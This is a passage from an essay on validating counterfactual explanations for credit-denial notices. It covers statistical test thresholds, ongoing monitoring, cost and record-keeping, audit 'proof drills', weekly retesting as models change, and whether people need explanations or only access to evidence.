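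### Setting the threshold

Requiring 59 correct statements out of 59 gives the same 95% confidence as the earlier test for anchors. To allow one error with that confidence, the validator needs 93 files. The validator must choose between these tests before starting. If the validator plans on 59 files, finds one error and then continues to 93, a method that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

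Explanations that are right 95% of the time may be good enough for internal validation, but 95% accuracy is a poor standard for notices. A lender that sends 10,000 notices a year would send 500 false ones. For an ordinary credit model, the lender could catch these errors with one extra query per notice, so it has no good reason to rely on average accuracy.

Some safety uses call for much lower failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 10,000 breaks a rule, a developer needs 29,956 random tests without a failure. Even then, only a proof or a test of every input can show that there are no exceptions.

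In safety cases, explanations help engineers find out why a system failed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument in which developers compare several possible causes of a failure, fix the likely one and show that the hazard is gone. Developers can use the explanation to decide what to fix, but the tests after the repair are the main evidence that the system is safer.

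### Monitoring and withdrawal

A grade should specify what evidence would change it. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) defines its ratings this way. Curators accept a highly credible item unless comparably strong evidence contradicts it, want corroboration for a medium one, and don't rely on a low one until it has been independently replicated. The same approach works for most claims about explanations, but not for universal claims such as "no allowed input breaks this rule", because a single counterexample refutes them no matter how much evidence supported them.

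If a lender rechecks 20 random notices each week and a fault makes 5% of notices wrong, the lender has a 64% chance of finding an error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. Monitoring the method's assumptions can be faster. For example, if everyone with a missed payment in the validation data also had high debt, the lender should watch for the first applicant who has a missed payment but not high debt.

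Replacing the model ends the validation but doesn't make earlier notices false. Version 12 would still have approved our applicant without the missed payment. But version 13 might deny her, so the notice should say it covers only the past decision. If the notice itself was wrong, the lender has to send her a correction. Lan and colleagues propose tracking the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, which would also help a lender find every notice affected by the same mistake.

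### Cost and paperwork

The cost of testing explanations depends mostly on the model. If a lender denies 1,000 people a day and tests ten changes for each, it needs 10,000 extra queries a day. A decision-tree model running on the lender's own computer can handle that easily. With a language model, the lender might run each applicant's original file and the ten changed versions 100 times each, or 1,100 runs per applicant. At one cent per run, that would cost $11,000 a day. The lender could test fewer changes or use a model that is easier to check.

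*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) suggests saving money by keeping a minimal record of most decisions and a full one only when the stakes are high or something looks unusual. But a denial caused by a wrong entry in a file may look ordinary, so a lender would do better to save the file and the model version for every denial. It could then test the change named in the notice immediately and run other queries only on request.

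A neat assurance case may also make a weak explanation look reliable. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will place unjustified trust in explanations presented as more rigorous than they are, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The Regulatory Review's *Training Records and the Limits of Compliance Evidence* similarly argues that staff training records may not reflect how an organisation performs in practice.

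The Regulatory Review also recommends "proof drills", in which an organisation must produce a record of a single outcome on demand. An auditor could pick an old denial at random and ask the lender to reproduce it and then rerun it with the change named in the notice. This would quickly reveal a lender that had written the right documents but couldn't repeat its own tests.

The people who approve an assurance case need testing too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that decision-makers explain the argument to a colleague, who must then be able to restate it. The decision-makers would also have to predict the effect of a change before seeing the result. For example, a manager at a bank could predict what the model would do if certain applicants cleared one of their flags. Neither exercise would stop the bank from reporting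 only changes that are true but unhelpful, so an auditor should also examine the record of every change the bank tried.

### Models that change every week

A claim about one past decision doesn't depend on the current model, as long as the evidence survives. According to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), a counterfactual claim about a model's behaviour requires either a model that someone can still run under comparable conditions or paired results saved at the time. A lender that rents its model from another company may lose access to old versions, so it should test the changed input on the day of the decision and save both outputs.

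Validation is harder to maintain because the lender has to repeat it for every version of the model. Software can run 59 tests overnight, but frequent testing gives a bad method many chances to pass by luck. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of passing a bad method, that method has a better than 90% chance of passing at least once in a year. The lender should therefore count recent failures against a method even if it passes this week. If a use requires a formal proof that takes longer than a week, the lender will have to update the model less often.

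### Are explanations needed at all?

Some critics would give people evidence about decisions rather than explanations. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) supports this view with 121 resolved cases in which people sought accountability for algorithmic decisions. They succeeded in 101 of the 108 cases with access to evidence, but in only 1 of the 13 without it. When people had access to evidence, their success rate was 94% whether they had a good explanation or none. All four cases with a good explanation but no access to evidence failed.

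These results don't prove that access to evidence caused the successes. Only 13 cases lacked that access, and people with stronger cases may have been more likely to obtain it. But the results give no sign that a better explanation helped people who already had the evidence.

A lender might claim that our applicant would have been approved without the missed payment, or that the missed payment alone was enough for a rejection. The critics are right that querying the model directly gives better evidence for these claims than an attribution does. But once the lender puts the query's result into words, it has written a counterfactual explanation. The critics' objection therefore applies only to explanations offered in place of such evidence.

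Attributions can still help people decide what to test. If a model has 30 yes-or-no features, a lender can test every change to one or two of them with only 465 queries and doesn't need an attribution. An attribution is more useful when the decision may depend on a larger combination of features and the lender has to choose where to start.

The explanation and its evidence can also go to different people. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) compares this to medicine, where a patient can understand a claim about how a drug works without reading the clinical trials, and a pharmacologist can check the trials. Our applicant needs a sentence telling her what would have changed the decision, and an auditor needs the saved file, the model and the query results that support that sentence.
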